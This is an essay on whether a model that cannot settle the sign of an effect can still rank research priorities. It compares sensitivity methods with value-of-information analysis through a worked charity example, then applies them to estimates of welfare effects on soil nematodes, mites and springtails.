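# Can a model that cannot tell good from bad still show which uncertainties matter most?

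## The question and the tools for ranking uncertainties

People choosing between actions under uncertainty often build a model, a set of equations that turns estimates about the world into an estimate of how much good each action would do. The uncertain quantities that go into the model are its *inputs*. The model produces a range of possible outcomes, usually summarized by the *expected value*, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The *sign* of an action is whether its net effect is positive (good) or negative (bad). Analysts use these models to choose actions. They also use them to decide what to research next, by ranking the inputs by how much it would help to know each one better.

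A model that gives a 55% probability that an action does harm is hardly better than a coin toss for deciding whether to act, but its author may still use it to argue that one particular input deserves a research programme. Vasco Grilo, who compares the cost-effectiveness of charities, took this position on the tiny animals that live in soil. In *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025), he put the probability that springtails have bad lives at 55.0%, could not say whether changes in farmland help or harm, and called it "crucial" to find out. The question is whether a model too weak to guide the action can still be trusted to guide the research.

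The argument for trusting it has four steps:

1. The stakes are large. If the action does good it does a lot of good, and likewise for harm.
2. The sign is open. On present estimates, good and harm are both live possibilities.
3. Someone who knew more might choose differently from someone who has to choose today.
4. So the input that decides the sign is worth studying, probably more than inputs that only affect the size of the effect.

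A model can rank uncertainties without knowing whether an effect is good or bad. For example, suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, and the treatment for one would worsen the other. A doctor who cannot tell which illness it is does not know what to prescribe, but still knows to order the test that would distinguish them.

The objection is that doctors have learned what each illness does from thousands of earlier patients, while the analyst may have no such grounds for a ranking. An analyst who guessed the inputs has in effect guessed the ranking too, because it is computed from them. In a model that adds up its inputs, the expected value depends only on each input's average, but ranking the inputs also requires the spread of each one around its average, and people usually know less about spreads than about averages. Hart and Gremaud (2018) state the worry formally in *Robustness of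 the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*. They note that analysts typically choose input distributions based on limited data or knowledge, and that a ranking is only useful if it survives changes in that choice.

### Three forms of sensitivity analysis

*Sensitivity analysis* is the study of how much of the uncertainty in a model's result comes from each input, whereas uncertainty analysis measures only how uncertain the result is. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) found that many published papers confuse the two.

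The simplest form of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. The analyst sets every input to its best guess, moves one to its lowest and then its highest plausible value, notes how far the result shifts, and resets it before moving on to the next. This shows how far off the result would be if that one estimate were wrong and all the others right. The method is good enough for a linear model, but for other models it leaves out nearly all the combinations that could occur. Saltelli and colleagues point out that with three inputs, the points the method can reach lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube of possible combinations. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills less than a quarter of one percent of the space. Around a third of the 280 highly cited papers in their review used the method anyway. Its results also depend on the range chosen for each input, and Vreman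 (2021) notes in a comment on decision models that analysts often choose the minimum and maximum arbitrarily.

The method can fail completely when we don't know whether an action's net effect is good or bad. Suppose the net effect is A × B, where A is the change in the size of some population and B is how good or bad life is for each member. Both range from −1 to 1, with a best guess of 0. Changing A alone leaves the net effect at 0 because B is 0, and changing B alone leaves it at 0 because A is 0. The method would therefore rate neither input as important, even though together they determine the net effect.

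Variance-based methods avoid this by letting all the inputs vary together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws many random combinations, runs the model on each, and measures the variance of the results (their average squared distance from the mean). The next step is to share that variance out among the inputs. For a result $Y$ and independent inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the *first-order Sobol' index* and the *total Sobol' index* of input $X_i$ are

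$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means every input except $X_i$. The term $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average result once $X_i$ is known and everything else still varies. If that average swings widely as $X_i$ changes, the first-order index is large. It answers the question: what share of the variance would disappear, on average, if we learned this input alone? The total index answers a different one: what share would remain if we learned everything except this input?

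The method splits the model's result into an overall mean, an effect for each input alone, an effect for each pair beyond their separate effects, and so on up to all the inputs at once. When the inputs are independent, the variances of these pieces sum to the total variance, which is why the shares add up. The first-order index counts only an input's own piece, while the total index adds every piece that involves the input, so a gap between them is a sign of interaction. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied the method to a ten-input model of how materials bear stress. One input alone accounted for about 70% of the variance, another for about 10%, and their interaction for 6%.

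In the A × B example, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely, the first-order index is 0 for both inputs and the total index is 1 for both. The total index therefore detects the effects that changing one input at a time missed.

But variance has its own weakness, because it ignores the decision. Adding a constant to every result of a model leaves all the Sobol' indices unchanged, yet a large enough constant can make an action that might have done harm certain to do good, leaving nothing to decide. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical case, in which Switzerland had to choose among three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground. Some geological factors might greatly alter the estimated chance that erosion exposes the waste without altering which site is best. Further study should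 go to the factors that could change the choice.

The third form measures this directly. Write $u(a, X)$ for how good the outcome is if one takes action $a$ and the inputs turn out to be $X$. The *value of resolving one input* is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X) \mid X_i]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)]$$

The last term is the expected value of the best choice on present knowledge. The first is the expected value of learning $X_i$, then choosing, averaged over all the values that $X_i$ might turn out to have. The *value of perfect information* follows the same pattern, except that one learns every input before choosing:

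$$V_{\text{perfect}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a u(a,X)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)]$$

This measure is how much better our choice would be, on average, if we first learned the input's true value. It is in the same units as the outcome, so we can compare it with the price of a study. It is an upper limit on the value of studying the input, since real studies seldom remove all uncertainty about it.

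Straub and colleagues work through a choice among three protective systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. Adding the expected damage under each system brings the totals to 18.31, 15.84 and 17.12 million, so the second system is the best choice. Learning the strength of the first system is worth €459,000, more than any other input, while learning the strength of the second is worth only €81,000. Learning the strength of the third is worth nothing, because that system costs 17 million even if it never fails, which is already more than the second system's expected total of 15.84 million. Learning the cost of a failure is worth only €2,000, although its standard deviation is a third of its mean.

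Learning two inputs together can be worth more than the sum of learning each alone. In the A × B example, suppose the choice is between acting and doing nothing. Learning A alone is worth 0, because B still averages 0 and the expected effect is 0 whatever A is. The same goes for B, so a research funder who scored the inputs one by one would turn down both studies. Yet learning both is worth 1/8, because one can then choose to act only when the product is positive.

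The variance-based and decision-based rankings agree in one special case. Straub and colleagues show that the first-order Sobol' index equals $V_i$ divided by the value of perfect information when the decision is how large to make some quantity, such as the capacity of a system, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. A choice between acting and not acting, where the concern is whether the effect is good or bad, does not have that form.

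### Why free information never lowers expected value

Under certain conditions, neither of these values can be negative. Philosophers usually credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and notes that Frank Ramsey also knew it but never published it.

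The theorem concerns someone who faces a decision and can first gather evidence without giving anything up. She has precise credences, meaning that each of her degrees of belief is a single number (credences in the form of ranges need separate treatment). She updates them by the standard Bayesian rule and then picks the option with the highest expected value. Exactly one of the things she might learn is true, and she will learn that one. Under these assumptions, her current credences give gathering the evidence before choosing at least as high an expected value as choosing now. The expected value is strictly higher if she gives any positive probability to a finding after which her current choice would no longer be the best. This last claim is a more exact version of the third step of the argument for research.

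This is because, whatever she learns, she can still do what she would have done anyway. If a finding leaves that option ranked first, she loses nothing, and if it puts another option first, she expects to gain by switching. The average gain over all possible findings, weighted by their present probabilities, is therefore zero or more.

This guarantee is about averages, and true evidence can still lead someone to a worse outcome. In Pettigrew's example, the weather is sunny, windy or rainy, each with probability one third. Staying in is worth 8 units. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so staying in is the better choice. Learning that it is not raining raises the average for going out to 10, so going out becomes the better choice. If it is in fact windy, going out yields only 6, less than the 8 from staying in without the evidence. Finding out whether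 it is raining before deciding is still worthwhile on average. Two times in three it is not raining, and going out has an expected value of 10. One time in three it is raining, and staying in is worth 8. The overall average is about 9.3, compared with 8 without finding out.

The condition about overlap matters too. Pettigrew imagines four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4 in a ring, where the evidence in each world rules out only the world opposite. Someone in world 1 learns that she is in 4, 1 or 2. Two of those are even, so she accepts a bet on "even" that pays 4 if right and costs 6 if wrong, but she loses because 1 is odd. In each of the other worlds, the evidence also leads her to accept a losing bet. Without the evidence, she would have refused to bet and lost nothing.

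### Why a near tie makes information valuable

The value of perfect information depends on how close the options are. Suppose the choice is between doing nothing, worth 0, and an action with uncertain net effect $Y$. This value is then $\mathbb{E}[\max(Y, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[Y], 0)$. Now shift the whole distribution of $Y$ upwards without changing its shape. While its mean is below zero, doing nothing is the best choice, and the value rises because we become more likely to switch to acting if we learn $Y$. Once the mean is above zero, acting is the best choice, and the value falls because we become less likely to switch to doing nothing. The value is therefore highest when the mean is zero and the options are tied, whatever the shape of the distribution.

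For a bell-shaped (normal) distribution the numbers are easy to work out. The last two columns are in standard deviations of $Y$.

| Probability that the action does harm | Expected value of acting | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +0.13 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 55% | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| 75% | −0.67 | 0.15 |
| 95% | −1.64 | 0.02 |

Between 45% and 55%, the recommendation changes from acting to not acting, but the value of information is the same at both ends and hardly changes in between. This partly answers the question, because it shows that a model can be nearly useless for choosing an action and still consistently show whether it is worth finding out more.

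But the value of information stays steady only if the standard deviation does. If the odds stay at 55% and the standard deviation doubles, the value of information doubles too. Two options can also be nearly tied because neither matters much, and then there is little to gain from learning which is better. The claim about ties therefore needs the qualifier "other things equal". The objection is strongest here, because the analyst has often made up the standard deviation.

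### What the choice of ranges does to a ranking

Evidence suggests that these choices matter in practice. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven methods to three environmental simulators and found that the methods mostly agreed on which inputs ranked high. They were far more concerned about the range the analyst allows each input, which can change the ranking considerably. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, cite work in which different input distributions changed the order of the Sobol' indices.

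Newman and colleagues describe one remedy, a sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis. The analyst collects the ranges that earlier studies used, treats them as uncertain, and repeats the ranking many times to see whether it holds. They did not do this for their own simulators because they judged the existing literature too limited or not applicable, so they relied on specialists to adjust the ranges. This problem is probably common, since the inputs whose ranges most need checking are often those that nobody has studied. Hart and Gremaud's test requires less. It searches for the small change in the input distributions that would shift a sensitivity index the most, and it reuses existing model runs.

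An input's range can also be too narrow, which is convenient because it makes the input look unimportant and the result look firmer than it is. Saltelli and colleagues cite Funtowicz and Ravetz, who classed as pseudo-science any case "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate".

None of these tests measures *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about the form of the model rather than the numbers put into it. They cannot rank an input that the model leaves out, even one that could change whether an action looks good or bad. The essay *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* (2025) gives the example of cutting cow farming, which looks good for animals until one considers that it may enlarge wild animal populations and so plausibly increase suffering. A ranking from a model with no input for wild animals would omit this uncertainty.

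## A small worked example with an uncertain sign

Suppose a charity has to decide whether to run a programme that does one unit of good for certain and also affects some wild animals. It knows neither how many animals the programme will affect nor whether the effect on them is good or bad. The value of acting is

$$V = 1 + N \cdot w$$

where $N$ is the number of animals and $w$ is the effect on each of them. Not acting is worth 0. The charity thinks $N$ is either 10 or 1,000, with equal odds, and that $w$ is −1 with probability 0.55 and +1 with probability 0.45. The two inputs are independent, so learning one gives no clue to the other. All the numbers are made up. A model this small is useful because one can check every step by hand, then change one assumption at a time and see which conclusions survive.

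| $N$ | $w$ | Probability | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0.275 | −9 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 0.275 | −999 |
| 10 | +1 | 0.225 | 11 |
| 1,000 | +1 | 0.225 | 1,001 |

The expected value of acting is −49.5, so a charity that goes by expected value will not act. This is weak advice, since there is a 45% chance that acting would have been better, possibly by as much as 1,001 units.

### What it is worth to learn each input

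Suppose the charity could learn $w$ before choosing. The average of $N$ is 505, so if $w$ is −1, acting has an expected value of 1 − 505 = −504, and the charity stays out, as it would have done anyway. If $w$ is +1, acting has an expected value of 1 + 505 = 506, and the charity acts. There is a 45% chance that $w$ is +1, so learning $w$ is worth 0.45 × 506 = 227.7.

Now suppose the charity could learn $N$ instead. If there are 1,000 animals, the expected value of acting is 1 − 100 = −99. If there are 10, it is 1 − 1 = 0. Neither is better than not acting, which has a value of 0, so learning $N$ is worth 0. Learning both inputs is worth 227.7, the same as learning $w$ alone.

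In this example, $w$ determines the decision because even the smallest possible side effect, 10 units, is larger than the certain benefit of 1. $N$ only affects how much is at stake.

### Driving the variance and changing the choice

An analyst who shared out the variance would come to a different view of $N$. For two independent inputs multiplied together, the variance splits into three pieces:

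$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[N]^2\operatorname{Var}(w)}_{w \text{ alone}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w]^2\operatorname{Var}(N)}_{N \text{ alone}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(N)\operatorname{Var}(w)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

With the charity's numbers, $w$ alone contributes about 252,475 (50.7% of the total), $N$ alone about 2,450 (0.5%), and their interaction about 242,575 (48.8%). Including the interaction, the total index is 99.5% for $w$ and 49.3% for $N$.

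Someone who read the total indices as a list of research priorities could reasonably pay for a count of the animals, even though the count would be worth nothing to the charity.

The first-order index seems to do better, since it gives $N$ only 0.5%, but that figure is low only because gains and losses nearly cancel at these odds, which leaves $N$ alone with little effect on the average. Suppose instead that $w$ is −1 with probability 0.9. The first-order index is now 46.6% for $N$ and 27.3% for $w$, and the total index also puts $N$ first, so following either ranking would mean funding the study of $N$. Yet resolving $N$ is still worth 0, because the charity stays out whether there are 10 animals or 1,000, while resolving $w$ is worth 50.6.

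Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, warns that variance-based rankings can mislead in this way. The two kinds of ranking can also differ in degree. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke (2013), in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, study a model with 21 correlated inputs and a choice between its result and 0. One kind of input has a first-order index of 31% and another has 6%, a ratio of about five to one, but the values of learning them are 0.265 and 0.002, a ratio of more than a hundred to one. Learning the weaker input would hardly ever change the sign of the expected result.

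Variance is the right measure when the task is to estimate something. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide which data would most improve estimates of how many people in Britain have HIV. Many policies draw on those estimates, and no single choice stands out. If the charity had to publish an accurate figure for $V$, it would want to know $N$ as well as $w$, because once it knew $w$ all the remaining uncertainty would come from $N$.

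It also matters whether the inputs are independent. The MUCM toolkit's *Example*, part of an online guide to analysing computer models, has a model with two uncertain inputs. If they are independent, learning the second is worth nothing, even though that input affects the model's result. If they are correlated, learning the second is worth 0.17, against 4.67 for the first, because it gives some information about the first. Learning the number of animals could be worth something in the same way if, say, large populations tended to be miserable.

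### Reversing the odds on the sign

Suppose the charity hears a new argument and raises its probability that $w$ is +1 from 0.45 to 0.55. The expected value of acting rises from −49.5 to +51.5, so the advice changes from not acting to acting. But resolving $w$ is now worth 226.8, almost the same as before.

The reason for doing the research has changed, but its value has barely changed. Before, the charity was going to stay out, and the research might have shown that it was missing 506 units of good. Now it is going to act, and the research might show that it would do 504 units of harm. Each discovery has a probability of 45%, so the value of the research was 227.7 units before and is 226.8 now. The small difference comes from the one unit of certain benefit.

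The same holds over a range of probabilities:

| Probability that $w$ = +1 | Expected value of acting | Better choice | Value of resolving $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −100 | Do not act | 202.4 |
| 0.45 | −49.5 | Do not act | 227.7 |
| 0.50 | +1 | Act | 252.0 |
| 0.55 | +51.5 | Act | 226.8 |
| 0.60 | +102 | Act | 201.6 |

Resolving $w$ is worth far more than resolving $N$ at every probability in the range, whatever a person with that range ought to do about the programme. Resolving $w$ is worth between about 202 and 252, while resolving $N$ is worth 0 over most of the range and never more than half a unit. Resolving $N$ is worth anything only when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.50, where acting can have a positive expected value with 10 animals and a negative one with 1,000. This agreement across the range is the strongest case for using a model that cannot tell good from bad to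 decide what to study.

This does require the range to be fairly narrow. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the value of resolving $w$ runs from about 50 to 252. That is still far from zero, but a study that costs 100 would be worth doing at the high end of those values and not at the low end.

### When the side effects may be tiny

So far the charity has been unsure about the sign but has taken for granted that the side effects are large. Suppose they are in fact 10,000 times smaller:

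$$V = 1 + \frac{N \cdot w}{10{,}000}$$

The side effects are now at most 0.1 in either direction, so $V$ always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The charity should act whatever $w$ is, so resolving $w$ is worth 0. The variance shares are still 50.7%, 0.5% and 48.8%, because dividing every side effect by the same number shrinks all three pieces of the variance in the same proportion. The shares are therefore the same whether or not the decision depends on $w$.

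This shows that the argument for research depends heavily on its first step, that the stakes are large. In the original model they were large because the analyst assumed values of 10 and 1,000 against a benefit of 1. If the larger value had been 10,000, resolving $w$ would have been worth 2,252.7 instead of 227.7, even with the same evidence about $w$.

An analyst who admits this will treat the scale as another uncertain input. Suppose the full scale and the tiny scale are equally likely. The expected value of acting is then about −24, so the charity doesn't act. Resolving $w$ is worth 114.1, still far more than the 0.5 from resolving the scale. Nearly all of the 114.1 comes from the full-scale case, because if the scale is tiny, the charity can gain at most its one certain unit.

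Counting how often each discovery would change the decision gives the opposite order. Learning the scale would change the charity's choice half the time, and learning $w$ would change it 45% of the time. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, warned against measures that count only the chance of a changed decision, because the gain from changing is often small. When learning the scale leads the charity to switch to acting, it gains only about one unit. The effect is milder in Straub and colleagues' choice among protective systems. Learning one of the factors behind the load would change the choice slightly more often than learning the strength of the first system (37% against 36% of the time), but it is worth less (€336,000 against €459,000).

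The charity may also doubt that even odds on the scale are right. The next table varies them.

| Probability of the full scale | Value of resolving $w$ | Value of resolving the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 227.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 114.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.05 |

$w$ stays in first place until the probability of the full scale falls to about 0.2%, so the analyst does not need to know the scale very well to get the order right. But the order holds only because the numbers under the larger hypothesis are so large that a 1% chance of that hypothesis outweighs a 99% chance of the other. Anyone who distrusts expected value in such cases will distrust the ranking too.

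The values themselves do change, and they determine whether a study is worth its price. The value of resolving $w$ falls by a factor of 100 between the first row and the fourth. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* draws a similar distinction for variance shares, which may change with the assumed distributions even where the inputs' relative importance does not.

The scale also matters because the charity must decide whether to pay for a study, whereas the value of resolving an input measures only how much it helps in choosing between acting and not acting. Suppose that a study of $w$ costs 100 units and that the two scales are equally likely. Commissioning the study straight away is worth 114.1 − 100 = 14.1. Now suppose the charity can check the scale first at no cost. Half the time it finds that the scale is tiny, skips the study and acts, for a gain of about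 1. The other half of the time it pays 100 for information worth 227.7. This plan is worth about 64.3 on average, so the check adds about 50, even though its value in the table is only 0.5. Scoring inputs one at a time misses this. In practice, a cheap check on the size of an effect may quite often be the sensible first step.

### From a ceiling to a research priority

The figure of 227.7 assumes a study that always settles the sign, costs nothing and leads straight to action. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), which gives guidance to people who fund medical research, uses figures of this kind as a first test. Research that costs more than the figure is not worth doing. If it costs less, it may be worthwhile, and the analyst then estimates the value of a study with a particular design and subtracts its cost. The guidance includes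 in that cost whatever the participants lose by receiving the treatment that looks worse.

The first reduction accounts for studies that get the answer wrong. Suppose a study of $w$ reports the right sign 70% of the time. It correctly reports a good effect with probability 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315, and the charity gains 506 by acting. It wrongly reports a good effect with probability 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165, and the charity loses 504 by acting. The study is therefore worth about 76, a third of the ceiling. At 60% reliability it is worth about 26, and at 55% only 0.5. Below that it is worth nothing, because the charity would not act whatever the study found. Evidence is often weakest on whether an effect is good or bad, so this reduction probably matters more for those questions than for most.

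Other studies visibly fail to give a usable answer. The charity then knows it has learned nothing, so one can multiply the ceiling by the chance of success. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown does this kind of calculation for GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to them. A trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a positive result. If the result is positive, GiveWell would move $10 million a year for ten years to a programme 11 times as cost-effective as giving cash. Otherwise that money would go to something 10 times as cost-effective as cash. After discounting, the trial is 12 times as cost-effective as cash, a little better than the alternative.

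The result depends heavily on the 30%. At 20%, the trial would come out at about 8 times cash, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Such estimates do change by about this much. Looking back on a tuberculosis research grant, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving thought it should have put the chance of success closer to 30% than to 40%. It also thought the grant would speed up adoption of the drug by nearly three years, instead of the one year it had first estimated, so the two errors had opposite effects on its estimate of the grant's value.

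The value of a trial also depends on whether anyone would act on its result. Andronis and Barton (2015), in *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation*, worked through a possible trial comparing two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer. On the usual assumption that every patient immediately receives whichever treatment the trial favours, the trial was worth £25 million. When they assumed instead that the share of patients receiving the better treatment would rise from half to three quarters over five years, the value fell to £8 million. Subtracting the cost of a trial from the first figure could make a bad investment look like a good one.

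GiveWell is better placed than a health system here because it controls where the money goes. Brown reports that a $4 million trial of cash incentives for vaccination found an effect 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess, and more than $100 million in grants followed. In another trial, of a programme that helped people migrate for work in the lean season, cost-effectiveness roughly halved, and GiveWell withheld about $5 million a year that it would probably have given. GiveWell spent about $39 million in 2025 on 18 grants meant to inform later decisions, according to its *Podcast Episode 26*. A researcher who studies the sign of an effect without such a funder should expect a larger reduction.

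Suppose the charity's study has a 30% chance of settling $w$, and that imperfect uptake cuts its value by the same proportion as in the lung cancer case, to about a third. The study would then be worth about 22 units, compared with the ceiling of 227.7. If it cost 50, it would not be worth doing, even though $w$ is the most important input in the model by a wide margin. An input with a ceiling of 60 that a cheap survey could reliably settle would be a better priority.

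One adjustment goes the other way. Information is useful every time someone faces the same choice, so the analyst multiplies its value by the number of such choices. In Fenwick and colleagues' example, information worth 2 units of health per patient, for 100 patients a year over five years, comes to about $47 million after discounting. The number of years makes a large difference, and they note that published studies typically use one year and then 10 to 20 years without clear justification.

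Research cannot reduce some uncertainties. In Straub and colleagues' example, the most valuable thing to know would be the largest load that the protective system will ever face. Knowing it would be worth €1.88 million, about four times as much as knowing the strength of the first system, but the load depends on chance events that have not happened yet. They therefore leave it out of the ranking. If $w$ depended on the weather over the next decade, the charity would have to leave it out too, and the figure of 227.7 would not help guide research.

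Finally, these figures are upper limits only if the model is right. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimated the value of knowing exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly is. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households, and GiveWell's top charities must look about ten times as cost-effective. The paper found that the information would be worth buying only if the funding at stake were 7 trillion times its cost, because in the model GiveDirectly was almost certain not to come out ahead. A commenter objected that the calculation confused confidence inside an argument with confidence that the argument is right. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the model is surely much greater than one in several trillion.

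The charity's model has the same weakness. Resolving $w$ is worth 0 if the analyst is certain that side effects are tiny, but 2.3 if the analyst allows a 1% chance of being wrong, which is more than twice the certain benefit of the programme. So a low ceiling can come from knowledge that the input does not matter, or from an assumption that nobody has checked.

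## Farming, land use and soil animals

The charity in the invented example had to weigh a small certain benefit against a large side effect that might be good or bad. Vasco Grilo argues that most real charities are in the same position, because almost anything they do changes how much land people farm, and a field holds a different number of tiny animals from the forest or grassland it replaced. *Soil invertebrates*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website where people discuss how to do the most good), lists nineteen of his posts from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time he withdrew most of his advice but continued to recommend research.

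### How the estimate works

Grilo's estimate of June 2025 covers nematodes (microscopic roundworms), mites, and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects). For each group he multiplied four numbers:

$$\text{effect per dollar} = L \times \Delta D \times R \times q$$

- $L$ is the extra farmland that a dollar brings about, in square metres farmed for a year.
- $\Delta D$ is the change in the number of animals per square metre when farmland replaces wild land.
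- $R$ is the animal's welfare range, the gap between the best and worst welfare it can have, as a fraction of a human's. Grilo extrapolated it from counts of neurons.
- $q$ is the average welfare of a wild animal as a fraction of a fully healthy one's. A negative $q$ means that suffering outweighs happiness.

The result is in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of fully healthy human life.

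By Grilo's figures, replacing tropical grassland with cropland reduces the number of nematodes under each square metre from 2.93 million to 1.24 million. Each nematode has a welfare range of 6.68 millionths of a human's and a $q$ of −0.67, so having 1.69 million fewer is worth about 7.6 QALYs a year. Mites and springtails bring the total to 8.15 on these assumptions, so farming one square metre for a year does as much good as about eight years of healthy human life.

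GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $4,130, which Grilo converted into 0.0157 extra years of human life per dollar. Each person in a low-income country accounts for about 8,700 square metres of farmland, so a dollar adds 137 square metres of farmland for a year. At 8.15 QALYs per square metre, soil animals gain about 1,100 QALYs, roughly 90,000 times the 0.0123 QALYs gained by the people whose lives the charities save.

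| Use of one dollar | Change in farmland (m² for a year) | Effect on intended beneficiaries (QALYs) | Effect on soil animals (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Impact Philanthropy Fund (health policy) | +1,640 | 0.148 | +13,400 |
| GiveWell's top charities | +137 | 0.0123 | +1,110 |
| Campaigns for slower-growing meat chickens | +93.9 | 1.67 | +765 |
| Buying beef | +51.6 | 0.0002 | +420 |
| Campaigns for cage-free eggs | +16.4 | 4.59 | +133 |
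| Veganuary (a month of vegan eating) | −24.9 | 0.0551 | −203 |
| School Plates (fewer meat dishes in schools) | −610 | 0.890 | −4,980 |

Each result has the same sign as its entry in the farmland column. Anything that expands farmland looks good, including buying beef and throwing it away, while the two campaigns against eating meat look harmful. Later that month, Grilo extended the comparison to eight animal foods in *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails hugely more than directly affected animals?*. The effect on soil animals ranged from about 9 times the effect on the farmed animals for shrimp to 11.7 million times for milk.

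One of these inputs, the number of nematodes, is less reliable than it looks. Grilo had counts of mites and springtails for each type of land, but no nematode counts in the form he needed, so he multiplied the number of mites and springtails by 51.5, the worldwide ratio of nematodes to those two groups. This assumes that the ratio is the same under a wheat field as under a forest. He asked the researchers behind the counts for a better method, and they did not know of one. Nematodes account for 93% of the effect in the grassland example, so the estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

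### Where the welfare guesses came from

Grilo got the values of $q$ by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 14 May 2025, for its best guess of the average welfare of each animal in the wild. It returned −67% for nematodes, −44% for mites and −38% for springtails. His prompt included some of his own estimates as a guide, four negative ones for farmed chickens and one positive one for humans, which may have pulled the answers downwards. Toby Crisford, a forum reader, gave ChatGPT the same prompt and got three positive numbers. Grilo agreed that positive values would reverse his conclusions about land. He replied that he had put little trust in the exact figures, and that the charity Ambitious Impact had independently guessed −42% for wild insects.

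Grilo chose the spread around these guesses himself. He gave each $q$ a normal distribution with 90% of the probability within 5 of the mean, and called these distributions "very tentative". For nematodes, that 90% range runs from −5.67 to 4.33, with a standard deviation of 3.04. The chance that their lives are bad is then 58.7%, against 55.8% for mites and 55.0% for springtails. Each percentage depends only on the guessed mean divided by the guessed standard deviation, so none of them is an empirical finding.

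The upper half of the distribution is hard to interpret. About 29% of the probability for nematodes lies above 1, which on this scale is the welfare of a fully healthy animal with almost no risk of dying. The average wild nematode is short-lived and exposed to predators and parasites, so it is difficult to see how it could be four times as well off as a healthy one in safety.

### The case for research without the sign

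Grilo's advice about land depends on the sign of $q$, but his advice about research does not. When he shared his posts, he told people to "ignore the signs" of his estimates of total welfare. He explained to a reader that the research recommendation depends only on the effects on soil animals being much larger than the effects on the intended beneficiaries. If they are, learning the sign of $q$ would show whether health charities, chicken campaigns and vegan campaigns do good or harm overall.

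The argument is correct about the sign. Suppose the choice is between expanding farmland, which removes some nematodes, and leaving the land alone. A unit is the number of nematodes worth one when $q = 1$. Acting on the best guess gains 0.67 per unit removed. Someone who knew the true $q$ would expand farmland only if $q$ was negative, and would gain about 1.58 per unit on average. Knowing $q$ is therefore worth about 0.91, more than the gain from acting on the guess. As in the invented example, a best guess of +67% would reverse the better choice but leave this value unchanged.

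In the next table, the average stays at −0.67 and only the distance from it to the ends of the 90% range changes.

| Assumed spread | Probability that lives are bad | Gain from acting on the best guess | Value of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 54% | 0.67 | 2.11 |
| ±5 (Grilo) | 59% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ±2.5 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| ±1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Halving the spread cuts the value of the research by almost two thirds, and at a spread of 1 the research has almost no value. Nobody has measured any of these spreads. Capping $q$ at 1, so that the average wild nematode can be no better off than a fully healthy one, lowers the value from 0.91 to 0.35. It also raises the gain from acting on the best guess to 1.23, because it removes the upper tail. The probability of a bad life is 58.7% with or without the cap, so a funder cannot use that probability to judge how much the research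 is worth.

Grilo made a related point in a later comment. He compared two distributions for $q$, both with an average of −0.25, one with a spread of 5 and the other with a spread of 50. He noted that the expected value of changing land use is the same under both, but research is worth more under the second. By the calculation used here, it is worth 1.09 under the first and 12.0 under the second. (He put the odds of bad lives at 50.9% and 50.1%, but he had miscalculated the standard deviations, and the correct figures are about 53% and 50.3%.) So two people can agree on the best guess, and nearly agree on the odds, even though research is worth eleven times as much under one person's distribution as under the other's.

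The claim that research is worth *something* is safer. It holds for any spread wide enough to leave real doubt, and most people who have thought about nematodes would admit to such doubt. But a funder comparing this research with other projects also needs a rough estimate of how much it is worth.

### How the advice changed

Before May 2025, Grilo left out interventions that change the number of wild animals, because he didn't know whether the animals' lives were good or bad. He then worked out that chicken welfare reforms might affect wild arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) more than they affect chickens. He reasoned that not knowing whether arthropods' lives are good or bad puts their expected welfare near zero, but that "exactly how close matters" when there are so many of them. The table lists the steps that followed.

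| Date | Recommendation | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
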